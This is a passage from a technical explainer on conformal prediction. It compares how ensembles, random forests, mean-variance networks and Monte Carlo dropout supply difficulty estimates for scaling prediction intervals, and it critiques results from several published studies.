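Dividing by the standard deviation works well when sparse data are the main source of difficulty. Papadopoulos generated data from a Gaussian process with constant noise and gave the model the correct settings. Dividing reduced the mean interval width from 1.38 to 1.21 at 90% target coverage and from 2.95 to 1.91 at 99%. He then made a tenth of the examples ten times as noisy and let the model estimate its settings. At 99%, dividing reduced the mean width only from 4.09 to 3.87. The noisy examples were chosen at random, so no difficulty estimate based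 on the inputs could have identified them.

His results on small real datasets were just as uneven. For a dataset on the performance of 209 computer processors, scaling reduced the mean interval width by 9% at 90% target coverage and by 53% at 99%. For a dataset of 167 servo motors, it widened the intervals by about 3% at 90%.

A neural network can learn a variance that does reflect noise. A mean-variance network has two outputs, ŷ(x) and σ̂(x), and training minimises the average of

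ln σ̂(x) + (y − ŷ(x))² / (2σ̂(x)²)

This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from a constant. A larger σ̂ reduces the penalty for errors but adds a separate penalty to every example. Raising σ̂ from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 8 to 1.9 if a prediction is off by 4, but raises it from 0 to 1.4 if the prediction is exactly right. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals their average squared error.

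But these are again training errors, which a network flexible enough to memorise its labels can drive towards zero. Shrinking σ̂ then lowers the loss further. Dividing by σ̂² also gives hard inputs less influence on the prediction, so an error where σ̂ = 4 counts a sixteenth as much as the same error where σ̂ = 1. Stopping training early, based on the loss on held-out examples, limits the first problem. Calibration corrects the overall scale of σ̂, but not wrong ratios between inputs.

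### Choosing the estimate that gives the narrowest intervals

Since accurate difficulty estimates don't necessarily give the narrowest intervals, Bellotti skipped the estimation of errors and tuned the normalised score for width directly.

The obstacle is that coverage is a count. Moving an interval's end slightly usually changes nothing, then suddenly adds or removes a whole example. Gradient descent, which improves parameters in small steps, needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Bellotti replaced each yes-or-no count with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the interval's ends. The method then minimises, in outline,

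(soft coverage − target coverage)² + λ × mean width

where λ sets the weight on width. Soft coverage only approximates real coverage, so this step guarantees nothing. The resulting ŷ and σ̂ go into ordinary split conformal prediction with a fresh calibration set, which restores the guarantee.

In Bellotti's experiments, the intervals became narrower on several datasets while coverage remained reliable. The best parameters depend on the target coverage, so someone who wants both 90% and 99% intervals should run the optimisation twice, whereas an error model needs fitting only once. Bellotti also tried other measures of inefficiency on house prices, because not every user wants to minimise average width.

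The 2020 experiments used only linear models. Lei and Bellotti (2023), in *Reliable Prediction Intervals with Directly Optimized Inductive Conformal Regression for Deep Learning*, extended the method to neural networks and reported that training can be unstable and that the results depend heavily on λ and the steepness of the sigmoid. A steep sigmoid is closer to the real count but harder to optimise. Even the best settings occasionally did worse than ordinary normalised scores.

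Their replacement includes the calibration step in training. They split the training data in two, use one part to compute the threshold q for the current parameters, and use the other to compute the mean width, 2q times the average σ̂(x). Gradient descent minimises only this width. The objective needs no penalty for missing the target coverage, because intervals that are too narrow on the calibration part raise q. Since q is the score of a single example, it changes continuously with the parameters, with a kink whenever a different example moves into the chosen rank.

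On six public datasets of tables and images, Lei and Bellotti found that this outperformed both the 2020 method and ordinary normalised scores. The final intervals still need a separate calibration set, because the training has adapted to both parts of its own data. The training also chooses σ̂ to shorten the average interval rather than to estimate error size, which can leave noisy inputs with too little coverage, as in the two-group example.

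## How does an ensemble estimate difficulty?

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, whose predictions are averaged. How much their predictions for an input differ can serve as an estimate of its difficulty. This estimate requires no error model or extra labelled examples.

With M models f₁, …, f_M, the prediction is their mean and the difficulty estimate is their standard deviation, called the ensemble spread:

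ŷ(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x)

σ̂(x) = √[ Σ (f_m(x) − ŷ(x))² / (M − 1) ]

Suppose five models predict 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 minutes for one journey, and 30, 36, 42, 48 and 54 for another. The mean prediction is 42 minutes for both, but the standard deviations are 1.6 and 9.5 minutes, so the second journey gets an interval six times as wide.

### Why models disagree more on some inputs

The models in an ensemble must differ for their predictions to spread, and one way to make them differ is to train each on a different random sample of the data. If a model predicts the average of the m training labels near x, and those labels have noise with standard deviation σ, then changing the sample moves the prediction by about σ/√m. With σ = 1, that is 0.2 where there are 25 examples nearby and 0.5 where there are four. With σ = 4 and 25 examples, it is 0.8. The models therefore disagree more where the data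 are sparse or noisy.

The other way is to train each model on the same data from a different random starting point, which is common with neural networks. The networks all fit the training examples, so their predictions are similar near those examples. Farther away, the predictions are less constrained by the data and depend more on the starting point. Whether the spread mainly measures noise or lack of data therefore depends on how the models were made to differ.

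### Random forests

A random forest is already an ensemble, so its spread costs almost nothing. The version that Boström and his co-workers tested goes as follows:

1. Grow a forest of 500 trees, considering only a random subset of the features at each split.
2. For each training example, compute the mean ŷ and the variance v of the out-of-bag predictions, which come from the trees that did not train on it.
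3. Compute the score |y − ŷ| / (v + β) for every training example, and find the threshold q at the usual rank.
4. Run a new input through all 500 trees, compute ŷ and v again, and return the interval ŷ ± q(v + β).

With a separate calibration set, step 2 would use all the trees. Out-of-bag predictions make that set unnecessary. However, the calibration scores then come from smaller forests than the new predictions do, which strictly speaking breaks exchangeability.

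Boström, Linusson and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating difficulty estimation for conformal regression forests*, compared this with plain scores and with the best method from the 2014 forest study by Johansson and colleagues. That method estimates difficulty from the errors of the k most similar training examples. If those examples have out-of-bag errors o₁, …, o_k and lie at distances d₁, …, d_k, the estimate is

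Σ(oᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

so closer neighbours count for more. They chose k between 1 and 45 for each training set, taking the value that gave the narrowest intervals, and added β = 0.01 to both difficulty estimates.

The comparison covered 33 public datasets with roughly 500 to 10,000 examples each, using ten-fold cross-validation. They rescaled the labels to run from 0 to 1, so a width of 0.2 is a fifth of the range of labels. The averages were:

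| | Plain score | Neighbours' errors | Variance of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width at 90% target coverage | 0.226 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| Width at 95% | 0.290 | 0.264 | 0.269 |
| Width at 99% | 0.445 | 0.383 | 0.391 |
| Seconds to calibrate | 0.002 | 73.1 | 0.004 |
| Seconds to compute the test intervals | under 0.001 | 8.35 | under 0.001 |

Boström and colleagues ranked the three methods by interval width on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain (a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test). Both scaled scores gave significantly narrower intervals than the plain score at all three levels, but they did not differ significantly from each other at any level. All three methods missed about as often as intended, although at 99% the variance method missed slightly less often than the neighbour method (0.9% against 1.1%).

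Growing the forest and collecting its predictions took about 3.4 seconds on average on 28 processor cores. After that, the neighbour method needed more than 80 seconds on one core, because it compares every training example with every other one. The variance method was over 20,000 times faster than the neighbour method. Better code would reduce the gap, but the number of comparisons would still grow with the square of the number of examples. The neighbour method also needs the training data whenever it makes a prediction, which is awkward on a phone or when the data are confidential.

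The gain at 90% target coverage averaged 4% but varied a lot between datasets. Using the variance narrowed the intervals on 28 of the 33 datasets and widened them on four. The width fell from 0.243 to 0.163 on the "mg" dataset but rose from 0.549 to 0.592 on "plastic". At 99% target coverage, the width on "plastic" rose from 0.807 to 0.943. The correlation between the difficulty estimate and the size of the error on "plastic" was −0.08, so the scaling only added noise. Across all datasets, the correlations averaged 0.38 for both methods, and the method with the higher correlation had the narrower intervals on 21 of the 33.

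The choice of β probably matters here too. Boström and colleagues used the variance of the trees, not the standard deviation, and a β of 0.01 equals the variance when the standard deviation is a tenth of the label range. If the trees have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2 on two inputs, the denominators are 0.0125 and 0.05. Their ratio is four, the same as the ratio of the standard deviations. Without β, it would be 16. But if the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.04, the denominators are 0.0101 and 0.0116, and the intervals are almost equally wide. So where the forest is very accurate, this β removes most of the scaling. It has less effect on the neighbour method, which averages errors without squaring them.

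The results fit this explanation. On the 12 datasets where plain intervals covered less than 15% of the label range at 90% target coverage, the neighbour method gave narrower intervals than the variance method nine times and wider ones twice. On the other 21 datasets, it gave narrower intervals ten times and wider ones nine times. A smaller β, or the standard deviation in place of the variance, might therefore have made the variance method the one that gave narrower intervals more often.

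### Separately trained neural networks

For neural networks, the usual version is a deep ensemble, which consists of M networks of the same design trained on the same examples from different random starting weights. For each calibration example and each new input x, the spread of the M networks' predictions serves as σ̂(x) in the standard procedure.

An ensemble of networks takes a lot of computation, unlike a forest. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that five networks take five times the computation of one, both to train and to make predictions. The training runs are independent, so they can run at the same time on different machines, but the total computation is the same.

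A small ensemble saves money, but the standard deviation of a few predictions is noisy, just like the label spread of a few neighbours. We can repeat the previous section's calculation for models whose predictions are normally distributed, on data where all inputs are equally hard. Dividing by the spread of five models then widens the average interval by 22% at 90% target coverage and by 68% at 99%. With 30 models, the increases are 2% and 6%. Scaling helps only if the gain from real differences in difficulty exceeds this widening.

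The raw spread also can't replace calibration. On the eight molecular datasets in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks*, uncalibrated 90% intervals from ensembles of five networks contained the true value only 34% to 84% of the time. One reason is that models trained on the same data share some errors, which don't add to the spread.

The threshold corrects for a spread that is too small by a similar factor everywhere. In *A Learned Atomic Bonding Scale beyond Electronegativity* (2026), 50 models predict the dipole moments of molecules, which measure how unevenly electric charge is distributed. The calibrated intervals extend 1.62 spreads either side of the prediction at 68% target coverage and 3.19 at 95%. If the spread were the true standard deviation of normal errors, these numbers would be about 0.99 and 1.96. The calibrated values are both 1.63 times as large, so the scaled errors have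 roughly the shape of a normal distribution but are about 60% larger than the spread implies.

### When sixteen networks agree on a wrong answer

A radiotherapy study shows how much the benefit can depend on what the intervals have to cover. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) trained 16 networks on data from 200 patients with head and neck cancer to predict the radiation dose at every point of a three-dimensional scan. Points within one patient are not exchangeable with points in another, so they gave each patient a single score. They calibrated on 50 patients and tested on another 50, and repeated this for 25 random splits.

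They tried two ways of combining the points. One takes the largest score in the patient, so that 90% of patients should have every point inside its interval. The other takes the score that 90% of the patient's points don't exceed, so that 90% of patients should have at least 90% of their points covered. The table gives the typical interval width in gray, the unit of radiation dose (the median within each patient, averaged over patients):

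| What must be covered | Score | Tumour target | Organs at risk | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of points | Plain | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% of points | Scaled | 8.6 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Every point | Plain | 45.5 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Every point | Scaled | 50.4 | 80.0 | 69 |

All four versions covered about 90% of patients, as intended. Scaling halved the width of the intervals in the tumour target when a tenth of the points could be missed. When every point had to be covered, scaling widened the intervals in all three regions. In the organs at risk, the intervals reached 80 gray, the whole range allowed, and were therefore uninformative.

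The likely cause is the small-denominator problem again. A patient's largest scaled score comes from the point with the highest ratio of error to spread. A scan has so many points that all 16 networks will usually happen to agree closely on a wrong dose at a few of them. Brodeur and colleagues added no constant to the spread, so nothing limited how large the scores at those points could become. The other score ignores the worst tenth of points.

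Some of the gain in the tumour target was also available without an ensemble. Brodeur and colleagues gave each region its own threshold, which reduced the plain score's width in the target from 17.9 to 8.6 gray. Adding scaling reduced it only to 8.1. In the rest of the body, scaling reduced the width from 19.2 to 12.6 gray. The ensemble's spread helped there because it separated easy points from hard ones within the region, which a regional threshold cannot do.

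### Several networks from one training run

A snapshot ensemble gets several networks from one training run. A network learns by taking small steps that reduce its error, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Normally the learning rate falls during training until the network settles into one solution. For a snapshot ensemble, we save a copy of the network at that point and raise the learning rate again. The larger steps push the network out of its current solution, and it settles into another as the rate falls, when we save another copy. The saved copies form the ensemble.

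In *Deep Confidence*, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2018) used this to predict how strongly molecules inhibit 24 proteins, using 203 to 5,207 molecules per protein. In one version, the learning rate started at 0.005, fell by 40% after every ten passes through the data, and returned to 0.005 after 50 passes. They kept 100 snapshots that were accurate enough on held-out data and compared them with 100 separately trained networks and a forest of 100 trees. The score was |y − ŷ| / e^σ̂, the exponential form from the nearest-neighbour paper.

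The snapshots' predictions were more alike than those of separately trained networks, especially when several snapshots came from the same cycle. The three kinds of ensemble (snapshots, separate networks and forests) did not differ significantly in accuracy, and their coverage closely followed the target. At 80% target coverage, the forests and the separate networks had about the same average interval width, and the snapshots' intervals were slightly wider.

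Cortés-Ciriano and Bender nevertheless conclude that their intervals are narrower than those from forests. Their results support only the claim that the widths varied less. Some forest intervals were more than six units wide, where one unit is a tenfold change in concentration. Less variation isn't necessarily an advantage, since a method that adapts well should give very different widths to easy and hard inputs. The difference in variation comes partly from the score. The forests' spreads were about three times as large as the networks', and the exponential turns this into much stronger scaling. For example, network spreads of 0.1 and 0.3 give widths in a ratio of 1.2, while forest spreads of 0.3 and 0.9 give a ratio of 1.8. The study had no plain score for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether dividing by the spread helped.

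It does show that one training run can replace 100 without making predictions much less accurate or intervals much wider. This reduces only training compute, because each new molecule still has to go through all 100 snapshots. *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs* (2026), which is about approximating the solutions of physical equations, describes another way to reduce training compute. Each network has random hidden weights, and only its output layer is fitted, by least squares. The paper's denominator is the spread plus 0.00000001, which prevents division by zero but, unlike a larger β, doesn't correct for spreads that are too small.

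### Variance inside the trees

Disagreement between members isn't the only variance that an ensemble can supply. Nolte, Ghosh and Pal (2024), in *Efficient Normalized Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification for Anti-Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction*, used a deep regression forest, a neural network whose last layers are replaced by decision trees, 15 in this case. An input doesn't follow a single path through such a tree. It reaches each leaf ℓ with some probability p_ℓ, and each leaf holds a normal distribution with mean μ_ℓ and variance σ_ℓ². The tree predicts the weighted average of the leaf means, and the variance of the mixture is

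Σ p_ℓ(σ_ℓ² + μ_ℓ²) − (Σ p_ℓμ_ℓ)²

If an input has probability ½ of reaching each of two leaves, with means of 2 and 4 and standard deviations of 0.5, the variance is 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from noise within the leaves and 1 from the difference between their means. Nolte and colleagues average this variance over the trees and use its square root as σ̂. In a second version, they add the ordinary spread between the trees' predictions.

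Their printed formula squares each p_ℓμ_ℓ separately before summing, so it does not give the variance of a mixture. If two equally likely leaves both had a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25, it would give 8.25 instead of 0.25. This may be a misprint. If their code did the same, σ̂ would grow with the predicted value even when the leaves agree, and on these data larger values do tend to have larger errors.

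The data were 10,838 measurements of how 24 cancer drugs affect 504 lines of cancer cells, on a scale from 0 to 8. The rivals used an ordinary neural network of similar accuracy, with plain scores, Monte Carlo dropout or a random forest as an error model. At 90% target coverage, averaged over five random splits, the results were:

| Difficulty estimate | Mean width | Coverage | True value up to 2 | 2 to 4 | Above 4 |
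|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain score) | not given | not given | 95% | 75% | 72% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.64 | 91% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Random forest error model | 1.06 | 70% | 73% | 63% | 59% |
| Variance inside the trees | 1.81 | 92% | 94% | 87% | 85% |
| The same plus spread between trees | 1.82 | 92% | 94% | 87% | 85% |

The deep regression forest gave intervals 31% narrower than dropout did, with slightly higher coverage. It also covered large values much better than the plain score did. Adding the spread between trees made almost no difference, so the gains came almost entirely from the variance inside the trees. Nolte and colleagues don't give a width for the plain score, so it's unclear whether any of the scaled intervals were narrower than unscaled ones.

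Nolte and colleagues attribute the error model's 70% coverage to too little training data, but a badly trained error model should still reach 90% overall, as long as it is fixed before calibration. With more than 1,000 calibration examples, chance can't explain a 20-point shortfall either. The results look as if the error model was trained on the calibration examples. Its scores on them would then be nearly equal, and the threshold would hardly rise with target coverage. The mean width indeed grew by only 15% between 70% and 90% target coverage, compared with 56% for the deep regression forest. These results are therefore poor evidence against error models in general.

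### Mixed ensembles and repeated draws

An ensemble can combine different kinds of models. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (Pathik, 2026) used 291 published experiments to predict how fast alloys corrode in molten salt. It averaged the predictions of four tree-based methods and used their standard deviation as the difficulty estimate. A standard deviation of only four predictions is very noisy, and part of it reflects differences in the methods' quality. The weakest method explained 64% of the variance in corrosion rates on held-out data, and the best explained 81%.

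Pathik limited the noise by setting β to the median spread. With this setting, an experiment on which all four methods agree exactly gets an interval half as wide as a typical one, and a spread three times the median only doubles the width. Coverage stayed close to the target over 600 random splits. At 90%, the intervals extended 0.41 either side of the prediction on a logarithmic scale, so a predicted rate of 1 would have an interval of about 0.3 to 2.0. He tested both plain and scaled scores but doesn't say which produced this width, so the gain from scaling is unknown.

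A single model can supply the spread if its output varies randomly between runs. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026) used a diffusion model, which generates its output from random noise, to infer from X-ray images how unevenly a fusion fuel capsule was heated. They ran the model 30 times per image and divided the error of the average prediction by the standard deviation of the 30 predictions. At 90% target coverage, the median interval was 5% narrower than the unscaled interval for one kind of unevenness and 7% narrower for another, with coverage of 90.5% and 89.0% respectively.

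They also tried estimating difficulty from the label spread of the 30 most similar training images. With the same 30-run average as the prediction, the median width matched the plain one in the first case and was 7% smaller in the second, though coverage was a little low at 88.4% and 88.6%. Label spread also works for a model that always gives the same answer, where repeated runs would have no spread.

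## How does Monte Carlo dropout estimate difficulty?

Monte Carlo dropout produces many slightly different predictions from a single trained neural network. It builds on dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting. At each training step, dropout sets the output of each unit in certain layers to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. It multiplies the outputs of the other units by 1/(1 − p) to keep the total signal the same on average. In a layer of 1,000 units with a dropout rate of 0.1, about 100 units are off at any step. Because a different random set is off at each step, the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit.

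After training, people normally leave all the units on, so the network gives the same prediction every time. For Monte Carlo dropout, we continue to switch units off at random and run each input through the network N times. If f_k(x) is the output of run k, the prediction and the difficulty estimate are

ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σ f_k(x)

σ̂(x) = √[ (1/N) Σ (f_k(x) − ŷ(x))² ]

These are the ensemble formulas with runs in place of models. Dividing by N instead of N − 1 changes every σ̂ by the same factor, which cancels. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, as long as calibration examples and new inputs use the same number of runs and the same dropout rate.

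Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout in 2016. They showed that the runs can be treated as approximate draws from a Bayesian distribution over networks that fit the training data. Later researchers have disputed how good this approximation is. Conformal prediction doesn't depend on its accuracy, because only the ratios of σ̂ between inputs matter.

### What makes the runs differ

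The spread has an exact formula if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. The prediction is then a sum of contributions c₁, c₂, …, one from each unit, and over many runs

σ̂(x) = √(p/(1 − p)) × √(c₁² + c₂² + …)

Suppose 42 units each add one minute to a predicted journey time. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread of predictions across runs is 2.2 minutes. For another journey, 100 units each add a minute and 58 each subtract one. The prediction is still 42 minutes, but the spread is 4.2, so this journey gets an interval almost twice as wide. Predictions differ most between runs when large contributions partly cancel. With dropout in several layers, the formula for the spread no longer holds exactly.

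The formula includes neither the labels nor the number of nearby training examples. The labels affect the spread only through the weights that the network learned from them, so there is no direct reason for the spread to be large where the labels are noisy.

Doubling every contribution doubles both the prediction and the spread, so larger predictions tend to get wider intervals. This helps if errors also grow with the predicted value, but it can widen the intervals too much. In the cancer-drug data of Nolte and colleagues, at 70% target coverage, plain intervals contained 77% of the true values up to 2 and 45% of those above 4. After scaling by dropout spread, they contained 66% and 93%.

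With fixed weights, the dropout rate p affects the difficulty estimate only through the factor √(p/(1 − p)), which is the same for every input and cancels. In practice, the rate also matters because networks trained at different rates learn different weights.

### Cheap to train, expensive to run

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but each prediction takes N runs. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* calls the additional computation small, but this is true only of training. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, timed a network with 33.7 million parameters that predicts the temperature across a computer chip. One run took 2.1 milliseconds, and a scaled interval based on 50 runs took 107 milliseconds. An ensemble of five networks took 10.5 milliseconds but needed five times the memory and five training runs.

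We can make the number of runs, N, large enough that chance hardly affects the spread. By the previous section's calculation for equally hard inputs, the noise in a spread from 100 runs widens the average interval by less than 1% at 90% target coverage and about 2% at 99%, far less than with five models. However, more runs only give a more precise measurement of the network's sensitivity to missing units, without making that sensitivity a better guide to the error.

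### The dropout conformal predictor

Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Reliable Prediction Errors for Deep Neural Networks Using Test-Time Dropout*, tested dropout on the same 24 proteins as in their snapshot study, again with one unit for each tenfold change in concentration. For each protein, they did the following:

1. Split the molecules at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
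2. Train a network with four hidden layers at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5.
3. Run each validation molecule through the network 100 times with dropout on, and compute the score |y − ŷ| / e^σ̂.
4. Take the 80th percentile of these scores as the threshold q.
5. Run each test molecule through 100 times and return the interval ŷ ± q·e^σ̂.

The experiment was repeated for 20 random splits, and the results were compared with those from forests of 100 trees, whose scores were scaled by the spread of the trees' predictions. The validation molecules used for calibration also determined when training stopped, so they were not a strictly separate calibration set.

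The networks and forests were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.55 to 0.80 units. Coverage followed the target closely at all three dropout rates. At 80% target coverage, the networks' intervals were about as wide on average as the forests', but their widths varied less from molecule to molecule.

The exponential accounts for much of this, as it did with the snapshots. If σ̂ runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the widest interval is only 22% wider than the narrowest. The dropout rate also no longer cancels out, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, which triples every spread in the formula above, makes the scaling stronger. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender did find that the spreads varied more at higher dropout rates.

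This form of the score also depends on the units of the label. The next table shows the same two molecules with their inhibition measured in different units:

| One unit of the label is | σ̂, easy molecule | σ̂, hard molecule | Ratio of widths with e^σ̂ | Ratio of widths with σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenfold change | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 3 |
| A doubling | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 3 |
| A tenth of the first unit | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.4 | 3 |

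The molecules and the network are the same in every row. Switching units would give different intervals, even after converting them back. Dividing σ̂ by its median first, as the nearest-neighbour paper does, avoids this.

Cortés-Ciriano and Bender used the exponential because an earlier comparison of scores on similar data had favoured it. It also avoids the small-denominator problem, but it produced intervals of nearly constant width. They didn't test a plain score, so we can't tell whether the 100 runs were any better than a single one.

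They also report that the dropout spread tracked the size of the error less well than the forest spread did, and connect this with the dropout spread's narrower range. But these are separate problems, because multiplying every σ̂ by three would widen the range without changing the correlation. A different score could therefore fix the narrow range, but not a weak correlation.

In a last test, Cortés-Ciriano and Bender used the intervals to choose molecules for the laboratory, selecting those whose whole interval lay above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs, and dropout and forests found similar numbers of truly potent molecules. This is weak evidence for the dropout spread, because when all intervals have nearly the same width, selecting by the lower end is almost the same as selecting by the prediction.

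### Dividing by the spread itself

In *Neural Networks based Conformal Prediction for Pipeline Structural Response*, El Mekkaoui, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) used the direct score, |y − ŷ| / σ̂. They wanted to predict the strain on an undersea pipeline when a ship's anchor hooks and drags it. Physical simulation is too slow to run for every combination of ship, anchor and seabed, so they trained networks on about 500 simulations with ten data points each. They compared dropout, at five rates from 0.1 to 0.5, with a mean-variance network, which outputs its own σ̂.

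If the errors are normal and σ̂ is their true standard deviation, intervals extending 2σ̂ either side of the prediction should cover about 95% of cases without calibration. At the lower dropout rates, coverage was well below that. At a rate of 0.5, it was 93.9%, with an average width of 11.4. Calibration for a 95% target raised coverage to 95.3% and the width to 13.4. After calibration, coverage was close to the target for all the networks. Dropout at 0.4 and 0.5 gave narrower calibrated intervals than the mean-variance network.

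El Mekkaoui and colleagues preferred a dropout rate of 0.5 over 0.4 because its coverage was better before calibration. That is a poor reason if people will use the calibrated intervals, since the threshold corrects the overall scale. They found that the calibrated intervals had similar coverage and width at the two rates. Their comparison also doesn't include a plain score.

A study of machine translation shows how little the raw scale matters. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, used a network that predicts how good human judges will find a translation. They turned each difficulty estimate into a 90% interval by assuming normal errors, then calibrated it:

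| Difficulty estimate | Coverage before calibration | Threshold | Coverage after | Average width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 100 runs | 24% | 8.01 | 90% | 2.63 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 29% | 7.06 | 91% | 3.07 |
| Mean-variance network | 82% | 1.31 | 90% | 2.30 |
| Error model | 86% | 1.14 | 90% | 2.49 |

The uncalibrated dropout intervals missed three quarters of the true scores. The conformal threshold made them eight times as wide, extending them to about 13 times the spread on either side of the prediction. The calibrated intervals were 14% narrower than the ensemble's but wider than those from the other two methods. The spread was much too small, but its ratios between inputs were good enough to give intervals of competitive width. Each method made its own predictions, which may explain part of the difference in width.

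Where we apply dropout in the network can also matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) used the same kind of network with a dropout rate of 0.1 and reports more useful spreads from applying dropout throughout the network: in the layers that process the text, the layer that pools their output and the final layers.

Chin is one of the few to compare dropout with a plain score on the same network. At 90% target coverage, both gave an average interval width of 0.019. Rounding could hide a difference of about 5%, but dropout didn't make the intervals much narrower despite using 50 times the computation. Coverage was 88.9% with the plain score and 89.1% with the scaled one. Chin treats this increase as a benefit of scaling, but it is tiny, and scaling isn't meant to change overall coverage. The scaled intervals were wider near heat sources, where Chin says the errors were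 larger, so they may still have covered the hard points more reliably.

Published formulas can contain leftover constants, so they are worth checking before use. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds the threshold q for a 95% target in the usual way, but gives the interval as ŷ ± 1.96·q·σ̂. The threshold q is meant to replace 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% normal interval. If the scaled errors were normal, using both would make the intervals almost twice as wide as necessary and cover 99.99% of cases. Kobayashi and colleagues report coverage close to the target, so their code may differ from the formula.

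### Methods that use dropout without dividing by it

The methods MC-CP and ConfMC combine dropout with conformal prediction, but neither uses a normalised score, so their results are not evidence about scaling.

Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2024), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction*, introduced MC-CP. It averages the dropout runs and passes the average to an existing conformal method. The spread appears beside the result as extra information but doesn't affect the interval or label set. For images, the existing method is RAPS, which adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, with a penalty that discourages long sets. The table shows results at 95% target coverage, along with a simpler conformal method that admits every label above a fixed probability:

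| Images | Simple: missed | Simple: labels | RAPS: missed | RAPS: labels | MC-CP: missed | MC-CP: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 3.5 | 3.3% | 4.4 | 1.5% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 39.3 | 4.8% | 41.7 | 3.5% | 39.3 |
| MNIST | 5.0% | 0.95 | 1.1% | 1.08 | 0.3% | 1.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.9% | 1.20 | 1.1% | 1.80 | 0.8% | 1.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.9% | 97.5 | 4.6% | 107.8 | 4.0% | 97.2 |

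MC-CP had lower miss rates and smaller sets than RAPS on all five datasets. Bethell and colleagues present the low miss rates as higher accuracy, but a user who asks for 95% coverage has accepted a 5% miss rate in exchange for smaller sets. The simple method came closest to that rate, and its sets were smaller than MC-CP's or about the same size.

As printed, the MC-CP algorithm also computes calibration scores with dropout off, then applies the threshold to averages of runs with dropout on. The rank argument requires calibration and test scores to be computed the same way, so MC-CP in this form has no coverage guarantee, and its coverage could as easily have been too low.

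For regression, MC-CP averages the quantile estimates that go into conformalized quantile regression. At 90% target coverage, it covered 93% to 98% of true values on five datasets, compared with 90% to 96% for the ordinary version. Bethell and colleagues describe the MC-CP intervals as slightly larger but don't report average widths. They also calibrated on only 2% of the test set. Even if all 506 houses in the Boston data had been in the test set, 2% would be about ten calibration examples, and a finite 90% interval needs at least nine.

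MC-CP's stopping rule is its most useful part for scaling. It ends the runs for an input once the variance has barely changed for a set number of runs in a row, called the patience. With a maximum of 1,000 runs and a patience of ten, MC-CP used about 500 runs per image on average, which cut the time from 35.5 to 18.0 seconds.

*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (Nava, Johny and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfMC, which uses the interval between two percentiles of the dropout runs. For an 80% interval, ConfMC tries wider and narrower percentile ranges on the calibration set and keeps the one that covers 80% of the examples, instead of using the usual 10th to 90th percentile range. The intervals can be lopsided, unlike those from a normalised score, and changing the target coverage requires no retraining.

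Nava and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, used 562 for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. Each cell gives coverage and average width at an 80% target:

| Dataset | Plain score | Quantile regression, calibrated | Dropout, uncalibrated | ConfMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 87%, 1.05 | 81%, 0.76 | 67%, 0.61 | 81%, 0.84 |
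| Speed of a graphics-chip program | 85%, 0.65 | 80%, 0.74 | 53%, 0.52 | 77%, 0.93 |
| Superconductors | 79%, 1.12 | 81%, 1.00 | 45%, 0.45 | 80%, 1.09 |
| Blog comments | 83%, 0.32 | 81%, 0.51 | 50%, 0.30 | 80%, 0.64 |
| News popularity | 83%, 0.91 | 74%, 0.35 | 68%, 0.45 | 81%, 0.62 |

Calibration corrected the coverage of the dropout intervals on almost every dataset. ConfMC's intervals were narrower than the plain ones on three datasets, but 43% wider on the graphics-chip data and twice as wide on the blog data. Calibrated quantile regression gave narrower intervals than ConfMC on all five, though its coverage also fell short of the target on news popularity. The plain score's 87% coverage on concrete is too far above the 80% target to be chance over 20 repetitions, so it was probably run incorrectly, and its intervals there may be too wide.

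ConfMC cannot widen an interval beyond the range from the lowest to the highest of its N predictions. With 100 normally distributed runs, that range extends about 2.5 spreads either side of the mean, whereas the translation scores needed 13. Scaling has no such limit, because a normalised score can multiply a small spread by as large a factor as necessary.

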